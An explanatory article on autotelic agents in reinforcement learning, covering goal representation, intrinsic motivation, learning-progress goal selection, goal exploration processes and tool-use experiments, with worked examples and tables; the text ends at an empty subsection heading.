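# Autotelic agents: how agents set their own goals, and when evolution favours them

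## What makes an agent autotelic?

An autotelic agent sets its own goals and learns to reach them. The word combines the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal). In artificial intelligence, it describes robots and learning programs that represent possible outcomes, choose some as goals, score their own attempts and improve with practice. Most learning programs instead work on tasks that engineers specify. Young children are the usual model for autotelic agents, since they spend much of their time on projects that nobody assigned. The term comes from 1970s psychology. Roboticists adopted it in the early 2000s, and it now has a technical definition in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards.

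### Rewards and goals

Take a robot arm fixed to a table. Within its reach are a red block, a cup and a joystick that steers a toy crane. A ball lies further off, where only the crane can push it. Reinforcement learning describes the arm's situation in a handful of terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles of the joints and the positions of the objects. An *action* is a command to the motors, and the physics of the table determines which state follows. The *policy* is the rule by which the arm picks an action in each state, and learning consists in changing that rule. After each step the arm receives a *reward*, a single number. What it learns to maximise is the *cumulative reward*, the sum over time, in which later rewards usually count for less:

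total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that in typical applications a task designer fixes in advance both the function that produces these numbers and the description of the state. A chess program, for instance, gets the position of the pieces as its state and a reward of 1, −1 or 0 for a win, a loss or a draw. This practice assumes the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some suitable reward. For the arm, an engineer who wants the ball to roll forward fast could make the reward proportional to the ball's forward speed. The arm receives the rewards but has no access to the function behind them, so it cannot work out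 what reward a different outcome would have produced.

An agent that sets goals needs that access. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), gives the current technical definition of a goal. It starts from a definition in psychology, where a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding, and turns this into a pair, g = (z, R). Here z is a compact description of an outcome, and R is a function that scores how close the agent has come to it. For the arm, z might be the coordinates on the table where the red block should end up. R might be the negative of the distance between the block and that point, or it might be 1 if the block lies within a centimetre of the point and 0 otherwise.

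Each set of coordinates defines a different goal, and the same formula scores them all. The policy now takes the goal as an input along with the state, so researchers call it a goal-conditioned policy. With the table in the same state, the arm reaches left for one goal and right for another. In this technical sense, having a goal means that the agent's actions depend on the goal input.

Amir and colleagues define a goal differently, as a ranking of possible streams of experience. For example, a hungry rat in a maze prefers routes that are likely to end at food, and the same rat prefers routes to water when it is thirsty. On their account, the goal also determines which differences between situations the animal needs to notice. The pair (z, R) is a narrower definition because it assumes some description of the world. Its advantage is that we can ask separately whether z and R came from the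 engineer or from the agent's own learning, since one may be built in and the other learned.

### From flow to robotics

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote his doctoral thesis on painters at work. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?*, he noticed that they entered an almost trancelike state while painting, then cared little for the finished canvas and wanted to start another. The behavioural psychology of the time predicted that the finished painting was the reward. In *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975), he and his students studied chess, rock climbing, dancing and surgery. He called an experience autotelic when people seek the activity for its own sake, and exotelic when they do it for a reward. His team soon began saying "flow" instead of "autotelic", a word they got from a climber who also wrote poetry. Only nine of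 the 30 climbers consistently reported the experience, and several dismissed the idea.

Whether an experience is autotelic depends on the person's motive, which an observer may be unable to see. In a passage from his later book *Flow*, reproduced in the blog post *Experiencing the Autotelic* (2022), Csikszentmihalyi compares two people who play the stock market, one to make money and the other to prove a skill at forecasting. Only the second has an autotelic experience, even if both end up with the same sum. Csikszentmihalyi also proposed that such experiences, which he called flow, arise when an activity's challenge matches the person's skill. An activity that is too easy causes boredom, and one that is too hard causes anxiety. Because skill grows with practice, the person has to keep looking for harder challenges.

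Luc Steels, a roboticist at the University of Brussels and Sony's laboratory in Paris, turned that last observation into a design principle for machines in 2004. He complained that the robots of the day either reacted to stimuli or followed a course of development that their designers had set with staged data and reward functions. *The Architecture of Flow* proposes an agent that tracks its own skill, estimates how challenging a situation is, and can raise or lower the challenge. The agent considers the balance between challenge and skill whenever it chooses an action, so it may choose one that serves the task at hand less well if that brings the two closer together. Once the robot arm reliably places the block to within a centimetre, such a program would raise the required precision to a millimetre. Steels adds that the agent must occasionally disrupt the levels it has settled on, or it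 will get stuck in a routine. The essay describes the design but does not include the simulation results, which are in other work.

From about 2009, researchers in developmental robotics, who build robots to model how infants develop, had robots generate target outcomes and practise reaching them. Colas and colleagues describe how this work then merged with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, and propose calling the resulting agents "autotelic".

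Csikszentmihalyi used "autotelic" to describe doing something for its own sake. In the survey's definition, an autotelic agent must be intrinsically motivated and must also generate the goals it pursues. A climber who follows a guide's route purely for pleasure has an autotelic experience in Csikszentmihalyi's sense, but doesn't meet the survey's definition because someone else chose the goal.

### Four abilities, in degrees

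In the survey's summary, autotelic agents learn to represent, generate, select and solve their own problems. The arm represents a goal as a description, such as "block at the far edge", together with a way to score attempts at it. It generates candidate goals from its goal space, the set of all goals it can represent. It then selects one candidate for the next attempt and solves it by learning a policy that reaches it.

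Few systems learn all of this, but Colas and colleagues call any architecture autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, even when an engineer has supplied everything else. An autotelic agent is more advanced the more of these abilities it learns.

Suppose first that an engineer types in a robot arm's target coordinates before every attempt and has also programmed the score, which is based on the arm's distance from the target. The arm may become good at reaching hundreds of targets, including some it never practised. It represents goals and learns to achieve them, but the engineer chooses them all, so the arm is goal-conditioned without being autotelic.

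Now the engineer lists every pairing of an object with a region of the table and programs how each is scored. At the start of each attempt, the program picks an entry without the engineer's help, either at random or by favouring entries on which its success rate has recently been changing. This arm is autotelic by the minimal standard. But if the list contains only positions on the table top, the arm will never try to drop the block into the cup, however long it runs.

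A third arm, which gets no list, learns from its own camera images which arrangements of objects can occur and how to measure the similarity between two arrangements. It uses both to propose targets and to score itself. Most programs of this type can only propose variations on what they have already encountered. One exception described in the survey is IMAGINE, whose goals are sentences. It detects templates in the sentences it knows and recombines them. An arm built this way that knew "put the block in the cup" and "push the ball" could propose "put the ball in the cup" before anything like that had happened on the table. IMAGINE still depends on a social partner for its vocabulary, because it learns language from the partner's descriptions of what it has done.

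The survey sorts 27 methods, published up to 2021, into these degrees. In twelve of them, engineers defined both the goal descriptions and the scoring functions, and the program only chose among goals. Nine learned the descriptions but used a scoring function that engineers wrote. Six learned both.

Because the entry requirement is low, whether a program counts as autotelic can depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. The survey's example is Agent57, a program that plays Atari video games. At the start of each episode, it selects a setting that fixes how much weight the game score gets relative to a bonus for exploring. Its developers never described this setting as a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that it can be read as one, and that Agent57 becomes autotelic, with no change to its code, once the selecting mechanism counts as part of the agent. The label is therefore not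 very informative for systems that barely qualify, and it is more useful to ask which of the four abilities a system has learned and which it was built with. The label also leaves open whether a goal produced by an engineer's selection rule is really the agent's own.

### Why a curious agent may have no goals

Intrinsic motivation is a drive to do an activity for its own sake. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. The criterion for programs has to be more mechanical. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a reward as intrinsic if the program computes it only from what the agent observes in its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment.

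Many quantities meet that criterion, and since a 2007 typology by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, researchers have sorted them into two families. Knowledge-based motivations concern prediction. The agent compares what happens with what it expected and earns reward for novelty, surprise, prediction errors or a reduction in those errors. Competence-based motivations concern control, and reward the agent for reaching goals it has generated or for getting better at reaching them. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes models that estimate the probability of success at each goal and generate high motivation while it is low.

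Learning progress, the recent change in how well an agent does, belongs to both families. In the 1990s, researchers used it to reward agents for improving their predictions. In 2007, Oudeyer and Kaplan suggested also rewarding gains in competence. An agent that "follows learning progress" therefore may or may not have goals.

With a knowledge-based reward, the robot arm's program predicts what the camera will show next and earns reward in proportion to its error. The arm will knock the block about as long as the block lands in unexpected places, and move on when the landings become predictable. The program holds no description of an outcome that it is trying to bring about, although its behaviour looks purposeful to an onlooker. Its policy takes only the state as input, so one cannot swap its goal for another and watch the behaviour change. The reward comes from inside the program, but the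 structure is still that of an ordinary reinforcement learner, with a single scoring function that an engineer chose. Colas and colleagues leave such methods out of the autotelic family for this reason. Engineers often add a curiosity bonus to a task reward to keep a program exploring when the task reward is rare.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of a language-model agent in a simulated world, still uses this distinction, listing curiosity methods separately from methods in which agents generate, select and practise their own goals. The distinction also affects what evolutionary evidence can show. If a population of simulated creatures evolves a preference for novelty, that is evidence about knowledge-based motivation, but the creatures may be unable to represent a goal.

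Some methods are hard to classify as autotelic or not. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports on simulated fruit flies trained without any external reward, using 20 algorithms from the curiosity, entropy and competence families. One of them, DIAYN, closely reproduced how individual real flies differ in their exploration. DIAYN gives the agent a skill number and rewards it when a second network can infer that number from the states the agent visits. Colas and colleagues count this as a full autotelic method, with the skill number as the goal and the second network as the scoring function, although they note that papers on such methods hardly ever mention goals. One objection is that the number describes no outcome until training links it to one, and that the program picks it at random. The match with the flies is therefore evidence that their exploration as a population covers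 many different states, but it does not establish that a fly sets itself goals.

### Self-set ends and sub-goals

An agent can also produce many goals without having any end of its own. Suppose the engineer assigns the arm the task of moving the ball. The ball moves only if the crane moves, and the crane moves only if the hand pushes the joystick, so a capable program will aim first at the joystick. That target is a sub-goal, because the program adopted it only as a step towards the assigned outcome. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy likewise picks a series of sub-goals to maximise the task reward, and a low-level policy learns to reach them. Good sub-goals are often bottlenecks, which are states that many successful attempts pass through, like a doorway between two rooms.

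Colas and colleagues exclude one group of such methods from the autotelic family because the high-level goals come from outside, but they include HAC and HIRO, two hierarchical methods, because these programs select sub-goals. The stricter reading is better for asking what an agent will do without instructions, because a sub-goal serves only the task above it. In principle, one can check whether a goal is only a sub-goal by withdrawing the task. A program that planned its way to the joystick as part of the task should then stop using it, whereas an autotelic arm might go on practising with it for hours. The check needs care, since a trained habit can outlast the reward that shaped it.

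By two recent definitions, today's software agents can be highly autonomous without being autotelic. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such agents, defines an autonomous AI agent as a system in which a language model makes and carries out multi-step plans toward goals a user has specified, without approval for each step. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, sets out five levels of autonomy. As the level rises, the agent takes over forming tasks, then breaking objectives into parts, then interpreting the objectives. The human owns the goal at all five levels, even though an agent at the top level may generate and reorder dozens of intermediate goals in an afternoon.

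An agent can pursue a goal for its own sake even if doing so later helps it achieve something else. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, imagines a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. The baby cannot stand or climb, and does not know that a chair could help, so he cannot plan how to reach the sweets. He does better to forget them and play. Months later he can walk and push chairs around, which brings the sweets within reach. Pushing chairs turned out to be useful for getting the sweets, but it was never a sub-goal, because he started doing it without the sweets in mind.

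## How does an agent explore by setting goals, step by step?

The baby who pushes chairs around gathers experience that will help with a goal he does not have yet. A goal exploration process is a program that learns in the same way. It picks a goal, tries to reach it, records what happened and uses the record for later goals, even very different ones. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) grouped several earlier robot-learning programs under one general framework, usually called IMGEP. A longer journal version (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2022) added two simulated environments and many more trials.

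### The loop

The simplest version needs no neural network and no model of physics, only a list of everything the agent has tried. Each entry holds the parameters of a movement (the numbers that fix how the joints move), the situation in which the movement began, and the outcome. The program then works as follows:

1. Make a few movements at random and store them.
2. Choose a goal from the goal space.
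3. Find the stored attempt whose outcome came nearest to that goal, from a similar starting situation.
4. Copy its parameters and change them slightly at random.
5. Carry out the new movement and observe the outcome.
6. Store the result under every goal it bears on, and go back to step 2.

Suppose an arm throws a ball across a level floor. Each throw has two parameters, the angle and speed of release. An empty can stands 2.4 metres away, and someone puts the ball and can back after each throw. The table shows three random throws followed by three rounds of the loop. The landing points come from the standard projectile formula, but the can's movements are invented.

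| Throw | Goal | Copied from | Angle and speed | Ball lands at | Can moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | random | 30°, 3.0 m/s | 0.79 m | 0 |
| B | none | random | 70°, 5.0 m/s | 1.64 m | 0 |
| C | none | random | 20°, 4.0 m/s | 1.05 m | 0 |
| D | ball at 2.00 m | B | 62°, 5.3 m/s | 2.37 m | 0.10 m |
| E | ball at 2.50 m | D | 60°, 5.4 m/s | 2.57 m | 0 |
| F | can back by 0.20 m | D | 60°, 5.2 m/s | 2.39 m | 0.16 m |

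In the first round, the program picks a landing point of 2.00 metres as its goal. Throw B landed nearest, so the program lowers B's angle a little and raises its speed. The new throw, D, goes too far and knocks the can, missing 2.00 metres by slightly more than B did. But the next goal is 2.50 metres, which D misses by only 0.13 metres, while B would have missed by 0.86. The third goal concerns the can instead of the landing point. Only D has ever moved the can, so the program varies D again and gets most of the way to the goal.

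This works because the program can score any stored outcome o against any goal g at any time. Here the score is the negative of the distance between them, −‖g − o‖. Throw D scores −0.37 for the goal of 2.00 metres and −0.13 for the goal of 2.50 metres. A program that recorded only success or failure at the current goal would have recorded D as a failure and learned little from it.

Random goals also lead the arm to throw farther. If the program draws landing points evenly between 0 and 10 metres, about three quarters of them now lie nearest to throw E, the longest so far, so most new throws will be variations on E. The arm may never reach 10 metres, but trying to still produces long throws. Forestier and colleagues point out that a random target usually lies closest to the edge of what the agent has already reached. They compare this way of exploring with novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm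 that breeds from the behaviours least like earlier ones.

A goal can be more than a place. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a wheeled robot that pushes a ball in a walled room and scores itself by

R = α·exp(−‖d − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²)

Here d is the displacement the robot chose for the ball, d₁ is the displacement it achieved, d₂ is its smallest distance from a wall, and d₃ is the energy it used. The robot sets a goal by picking d and the weights α and β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, it tries to move the ball by d while saving energy, and the walls don't matter. With α = 0 and β = 1, it only tries to keep away from the walls.

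The full scheme runs a second, slower loop alongside the first. The first loop explores, which requires a record that the program can update after every attempt but doesn't require precise results. The second loop uses the accumulated record to train a more accurate policy for later use.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Step 2 leaves open which goal to choose. Random choice is enough to make the loop work, but it wastes practice if many goals are already easy or will always be impossible. The usual remedy is to favour goals on which the agent is improving. For a group of goals, learning progress is the difference between two averages:

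LP = |C_new − C_old|

C_new is the agent's average success over its latest n attempts at goals in the group, and C_old is its average over the n attempts before those. A common rule then gives 80 per cent of practice to the groups in proportion to their progress and spreads the other 20 per cent evenly. With K groups, group k receives

share = 0.8 × LP_k / (sum of all LP) + 0.2 / K

Suppose the throwing arm has three groups of goals. It has mastered the first, landing the ball anywhere within a metre, and is getting better at the second, hitting the can. In the third, the goal is for a dog that wanders about the room to be standing on a chosen mat when the ball lands. The arm has no influence over the dog, which is on the right mat 10 per cent of the time.

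| Goal group | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball within a metre (mastered) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7% |
| Hitting the can (learnable) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 87% |
| Dog on the mat (uncontrollable) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 7% |

The can's share is 0.8 × 0.30/0.30 + 0.2/3, or about 87 per cent. The other two groups each get only a third of the 20 per cent that is split evenly. This small share matters because a group that shows no progress today may become learnable after the agent acquires another skill, and the agent can notice the change only if it still tries the group occasionally.

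If the dog happens to stand on the right mat more often for a while, success in the third group appears to rise from 0.10 to 0.30, and the program measures progress of 0.20. The dog's share then jumps from about 7 to about 39 per cent, and the can's falls to about 55 per cent.

Selecting goals by progress can therefore go wrong, but selecting them by prediction error is worse. The recent failure rate, a simple stand-in for prediction error, is 0.05 for the ball, 0.50 for the can and 0.90 for the dog. If the agent applies the same rule to these numbers, the dog gets 56 per cent of practice. Once the arm has learned to hit the can and fails only 5 per cent of the time, the dog's share rises to 79 per cent. More practice cannot reduce that share, because the dog's failure rate really is 0.90. The false progress on the dog, by contrast, came from sampling error, and a better estimate will be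 closer to the true value of zero.

Researchers call something like the dog a distractor, and they call this weakness of error-seeking programs the noisy-distractor problem. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, argue that the problem is hard to avoid outside the laboratory. Many methods for choosing what to learn next assume that the whole world is learnable and equally noisy everywhere. But an ordinary room contains things a robot cannot learn, and a search for the largest errors may get stuck on those things.

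Averaging over more attempts makes the estimate of progress more reliable but delays it. With ten attempts in each average, a rise from 0.10 to 0.30 means one success followed by three. If the true rate stays at 0.10, two such averages will still differ by 0.20 or more in about a quarter of comparisons. With 100 attempts in each average, a gap that large almost never occurs by chance, but the program needs 200 attempts at a group before it has any estimate. By then, it may have mastered an easy group without ever detecting progress there.

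The absolute value in the formula makes the problem worse, because falls count as much as rises and chance fluctuations cannot cancel out. With averages of ten attempts, the dog would appear to make progress of about 0.10 on average, and with averages of 100, about 0.03. Baranes and Oudeyer use the absolute value anyway because, if part of a robot's body breaks and its success at familiar goals drops, they want the program to return to those goals and check whether it can recover.

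### Goal babbling and region splitting

So far the groups of goals have been given in advance. When an agent's goals are points in space to reach for, they have no obvious groups, and the agent may not even know which points it can reach.

Robots that learn to reach often begin with motor babbling, in which they send random commands to their joints and watch where the hand goes. In goal babbling, a robot picks random places and tries to move its hand there, long before it can do this well. The term comes from work by Rolf, Steil and Gienger in 2010, and *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) describes goal exploration processes as closely related to goal babbling. Goal babbling has an advantage because an arm with many joints is redundant, meaning it can put its hand in the same spot in countless ways, so most random commands teach the robot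 another way to do something it can already do. Baranes and Oudeyer compare learning ten ways to push a ball forward with learning to push it in ten directions.

Their program, SAGG-RIAC, combines goal babbling with learning progress and works out its own groups. It starts by treating the whole goal space as a single region. After 50 attempts in a region, it tries out a number of random cuts and keeps the one with the highest value of

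n₁ × n₂ × |LP₁ − LP₂|

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempted goals on either side of the cut, and LP₁ and LP₂ are the learning progress on either side. The last factor favours cuts that separate places where the robot is improving from places where it isn't. The first two factors penalise a cut that leaves one side almost empty. Each new region splits in turn once it has collected 50 attempts.

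The program chooses a goal in one of three ways. In about 70 per cent of cases it picks a region, with a probability that grows with its progress there, and takes a random point inside it. In about 20 per cent it takes a random point from the whole space. In the remaining 10 per cent it picks a region based on progress and sets a goal close to the one on which it has done worst.

Baranes and Oudeyer tried this on a simulated arm with 15 joints. The arm was 50 units long, but goals could lie anywhere in a rectangle of 150 by 300 units, so less than a ninth of the goal space was within reach. The robot had to discover this itself. It scored each attempt by dividing the final distance between hand and goal by the starting distance, and it had 30,000 small movements in which to learn.

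At first the robot chose goals near the resting position of its hand. Then, for a while, it chose almost only impossible goals. The early cuts were coarse, so some large, mostly unreachable regions contained a thin strip that the arm could reach. The first attempts in that strip succeeded, which gave the region a high average. The average fell as the robot tried other points there. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, it counted this fall as progress, and the robot practised in the region even more. Further cuts separated the strip from the rest, and the robot then concentrated on what it could reach.

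The paper also covers a four-legged robot that learned to walk in all directions and an arm that learned to place the float of a fishing rod. Baranes and Oudeyer report that, across the experiments, choosing goals by progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random, and that exploring among goals can be much faster than exploring among motor commands.

### Active Model Babbling

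In a room full of objects, most goals are impossible if each goal has to specify the final position of every object at once. For example, a single movement can't put one toy on the far left and another on the far right. Active Model Babbling, the method that Forestier and colleagues tested, gives each object its own goal space. The agent chooses an object, then a goal for that object alone. It still records what happened to all the others, so a movement aimed at one object can later serve as the starting point for moving another.

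The agent chooses an object at random 20 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses by learning progress, much as in the example with the dog. In four attempts out of five, it varies a stored movement to discover something new. It ignores these attempts when it measures progress, so its random variations don't affect the measurement. In the fifth attempt, it repeats its best stored movement unchanged and compares the score with the one it got at the most similar earlier goal. A drop in success counts as negative progress, so it doesn't make the agent more likely to choose that object.

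The method also changes how the agent varies a movement. For example, an arm may have to grasp a stick before it can do anything with it. If the program alters the whole movement at random, the gripper will usually miss the stick, and the rest of the attempt is useless. Active Model Babbling looks up when the chosen object began to move in the stored attempt and changes only the part of the movement after that moment. The gripper therefore still picks up the stick, but the arm does something different with it.

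### The tool-use experiments

Forestier and colleagues built three environments in which an agent can reach some objects only by means of others:

- **Simulated arm.** A flat, simulated arm with three joints and a gripper can pick up two sticks, one tipped with a magnet and the other with Velcro. Each stick can drag one toy that is otherwise out of reach. Ten of the 15 objects are distractors, among them a cat and a dog that move at random.
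- **Minecraft.** A character in the video game has ten seconds per attempt to cross an arena with water holes. It can pick up a pickaxe, break a row of blocks with it and then push a cart along a track. A shovel also lies in the arena but has no use.
- **Humanoid robot.** The robot, a 3D-printed torso called Poppy, moves its left arm in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steers a smaller toy robot, which can push a tennis ball. A fast ball switches on a light, and a ball that touches the edge of its arena makes a sound. The left joystick controls nothing. Eight of the 15 objects are distractors.

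No environment gave the agents a task. The researchers compared six ways of choosing what to try. They divided each object's range of positions into a grid and measured the percentage of cells the agent had covered by the end of a trial. For each condition, they ran 100 trials of 100,000 attempts with the simulated arm, 20 or 42 trials of 40,000 attempts in Minecraft, and between 6 and 23 trials of 20,000 attempts on the real robot. The table gives the median results for four of the objects.

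| How the agent chooses | Magnet stick (simulated arm) | Pickaxe (Minecraft) | Right joystick (robot) | Light (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements, no goals | 0 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Goals for one hard object only | 0 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Random goals for all objects at once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Random object, then a goal for it | 36 | 35 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Object by learning progress, then a goal for it | 61 | 45 | 18 | 3.6 |
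| Objects in an order fixed by the engineers | 67 | 51 | 17 | 2.2 |

In the simulation, the agents first learned to move the hand, then the sticks, then the toys. No one had programmed this order, and nothing in the program marked the sticks as tools. The order arose from how often the agent touched each object by accident. Random movements almost never touched the magnet stick. When the agent practised with its hand, it moved the stick in about 1.5 per cent of attempts. When it practised with the stick, it moved the stick in 93 per cent of attempts and the toy in about 0.1 per cent, or ten in 10,000. Even one contact with the toy is enough, because the agent can then start from that stored movement for every later goal involving the toy.

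In Minecraft, a character that acted at random found the pickaxe about once in 2,500 episodes and broke a block about once in 400,000. It never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. When the agent practised moving around, it found the pickaxe in about 10 per cent of attempts. When it practised with the pickaxe, it broke a block in about 1 per cent, and when it practised with the blocks, it found the cart in about 8 per cent. In two runs that Forestier and colleagues plotted, the agent discovered the cart after about 14,000 and 26,000 episodes.

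The humanoid progressed from moving its hand to moving the left joystick, then the right joystick, the toy robot and the ball. In some runs, it also discovered the light and the sound. Practising with the left joystick was the best way to discover the right joystick, and moved it in 3.3 per cent of attempts. Practising with the right joystick then moved the toy robot in 23 per cent of attempts. An engineer who listed only the objects needed to move the ball would have left out the left joystick, even though it helped the humanoid discover the right one.

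These figures measure variety, not control. In Minecraft, the researchers also asked trained agents to hit specified targets. The median agent that followed learning progress reached 45 per cent of the pickaxe goals, some of which were impossible, and 11 per cent of the cart goals. Agents that chose objects at random reached 40 and 9 per cent. The difference was statistically significant for the pickaxe but not for the cart. So the agents had discovered how to move the cart, but few could reliably move it to a given target.

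### Which parts of the method did the work?

Following learning progress helped mainly by steering the agents away from distractors. When Forestier and colleagues repeated the simulated experiment without the ten distractors, agents that chose objects at random explored about as well as those that followed learning progress. With the distractors present, the random agents did worse, while the others did not decline significantly. Much of this difference arises because an agent that picks at random among 15 objects spends two thirds of its practice on the ten that never respond.

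The benefit also took many trials to show up. In the 2017 version, Forestier and colleagues ran the humanoid for three trials per condition, each with 5,000 attempts and lasting about ten hours. They found no clear difference between choosing objects at random and choosing them by progress. In the later experiment, with 16 and 23 trials of 20,000 attempts, the robot explored both joysticks, the ball, the light and the sound significantly more widely when it chose objects by progress.

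How the program varied movements mattered at least as much. When Forestier and colleagues let it alter whole movements, agents trying to move the magnet stick succeeded in 7 per cent of attempts by the end of training, compared with 95 per cent when it left the part of each movement before contact unchanged. Altering whole movements also reduced coverage of the stick's positions from just over 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

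That result makes another comparison harder to interpret. The agents that set goals for all objects at once covered 11 per cent, and the researchers take the large gap as evidence for separate goal spaces. But those agents also varied whole movements, and agents with separate goal spaces that did the same covered only 13 per cent. Most of the gap for the stick in the simulation may therefore come from how the program varied movements. Separate goal spaces would still be necessary, because the program can preserve the approach to an object only if the goal identifies one object.

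### What later work kept

These programs needed little computing power and few attempts. The humanoid's learning software fitted on a Raspberry Pi 3, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, and the robot made 20,000 attempts, whereas deep reinforcement learning commonly took millions of steps. But engineers gave the agents a system that located and tracked every object, along with a ready-made goal space for each. By the standard of the survey by Colas and colleagues, the agents selected their own goals but had not learned how to represent them. Forestier and colleagues also acknowledge that a list of fixed movements adapts poorly to new starting situations.

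Later researchers replaced those parts but kept the loop. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, the agent learns its own representation of goals instead of using a ready-made goal space. CURIOUS, a program from 2019, replaced the list of movements with a single neural network, but still chose its goals by learning progress and reused old attempts for new goals.

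Others used the loop outside robotics. In 2020, a team of chemists applied it to oil droplets that propel themselves through water. A recipe took the place of the movement, its parameters were the concentrations of the ingredients, and the outcome was how the droplets behaved. The same year, another group used the loop to search for self-organising patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, and their program learned its goal space during the search.

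## How do neural-network agents represent and learn their own goals?

The throwing arm looked up its best earlier throw in a list. A list like this is hard to use with raw camera images, and most later agents instead store what they learn in a neural network, which computes an action from the current situation and the goal.

### One network for many goals

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a when the agent is in state s and pursuing goal g. Alongside it, most agents learn a goal-conditioned value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from state s if the agent uses the policy π to pursue g:

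V(s, g) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, g, π ]

E is the average over possible futures. The sum is the usual cumulative reward, with rewards given by g's scoring function. If the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 before that, V is close to 1 when the goal is a step or two away and shrinks with distance.

Suppose an agent moves on a grid of 25 squares, any of which can be its goal. HORDE, a design from 2011, would learn a separate value function for each square, although each function could use experience the agent gathered while pursuing other goals. In 2015, Universal Value Function Approximators replaced the separate functions with a single network, which on this grid would take two numbers for the agent's position and two for the goal. Colas and colleagues report that such networks transferred what they learned between goals and generalised well to new ones. Because all goals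 share the same weights, an adjustment that helps the agent reach (3,4) also changes how it heads for (3,5), which can help because most of the route is the same. However, training on new goals can also overwrite older skills.

Joining the goal to the state works when both are short lists of numbers. When the goal is a sentence, later networks use it to compute a multiplier for each feature of the state. The multipliers for "Grasp the red block" could strengthen the features that respond to red objects and weaken the rest.

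### Learning from a missed goal

Early in training, an agent misses nearly every goal it sets. Suppose it starts at (3,2), aims for (5,5) and has six moves, one more than it needs. It wanders off to the left and ends at (3,4). The reward is 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 otherwise, so the attempt earns nothing. Hindsight relabelling stores the attempt a second time, with (3,4) written in as the goal:

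| Move | From | To | Reward if the goal is (5,5) | Reward if the goal is (3,4) | Discounted total for (3,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,2) | (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 2 | (2,2) | (1,2) | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 3 | (1,2) | (1,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (1,3) | (1,4) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | (1,4) | (2,4) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | (2,4) | (3,4) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the discounted sum of rewards from each move onwards, with γ = 0.9. The network can now train on the failed attempt as a successful example of getting to (3,4). The agent also passed through five other squares, so the program could store the same six moves as a success for each of those.

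The relabelled route is poor, with a value of 0.59 from the start, compared with 0.9 for the two-move route straight up through (3,3). But it gives the agent something to improve, which a column of zeros does not. As the agent collects successes for squares all over the grid, the network learns how moves relate to goal coordinates in general, which eventually helps the agent reach (5,5) too.

The throwing arm used the same idea when it stored throw D under every goal the throw was relevant to. Relabelling is legitimate because the physics of the grid does not depend on the agent's goal. The idea dates from 1993 and was revived in deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Colas and colleagues credit that revival with greatly reducing the experience agents need and with much of the later interest in goal-conditioned methods. Relabelling can mislead an agent when the outcome was due to luck. If the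 floor is slippery and the agent slid into (3,4) by accident, relabelling records its actions as a way to get there.

### Target states and images

Coordinates are the simplest way to describe a goal. An engineer chooses the numbers, such as the coordinates of a block, and the agent can aim for any values of those numbers but for nothing else.

An agent with a camera can use a picture as its goal and try to make the scene match. It then doesn't need a list of objects, but the picture includes details that don't matter to the goal. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) uses the colour of the sky as an example. An agent trying to get to the garden should count itself successful whatever colour the sky is, and it should never set itself the goal of changing the sky.

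Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel would be a crude test of whether the agent has reached its goal, so most of these agents first train a generative model. This network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and can produce new codes of the same kind. The agent samples a code as its goal and scores itself by the distance between that code and the code of what it sees now. It has learned its own goal descriptions, but the engineer still supplies the distance formula.

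That formula can be badly wrong. Two spots on either side of a wall may have similar codes even though the walk between them is long. Some agents therefore also learn the distance, for example by estimating from experience how many steps separate two states. Another method learns a measure of similarity based on the parts of the scene the agent can control, so differences in the sky don't affect it.

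A single picture cannot express the goal "grasp any red object". Colas and colleagues found that all the methods they reviewed used goals that the agent can check from one state, which excludes goals that depend on the past, such as jumping twice. A designer can make such goals checkable by adding a memory of the past to the state, such as the difference between the present scene and the first one.

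### Skills that a second network can recognise

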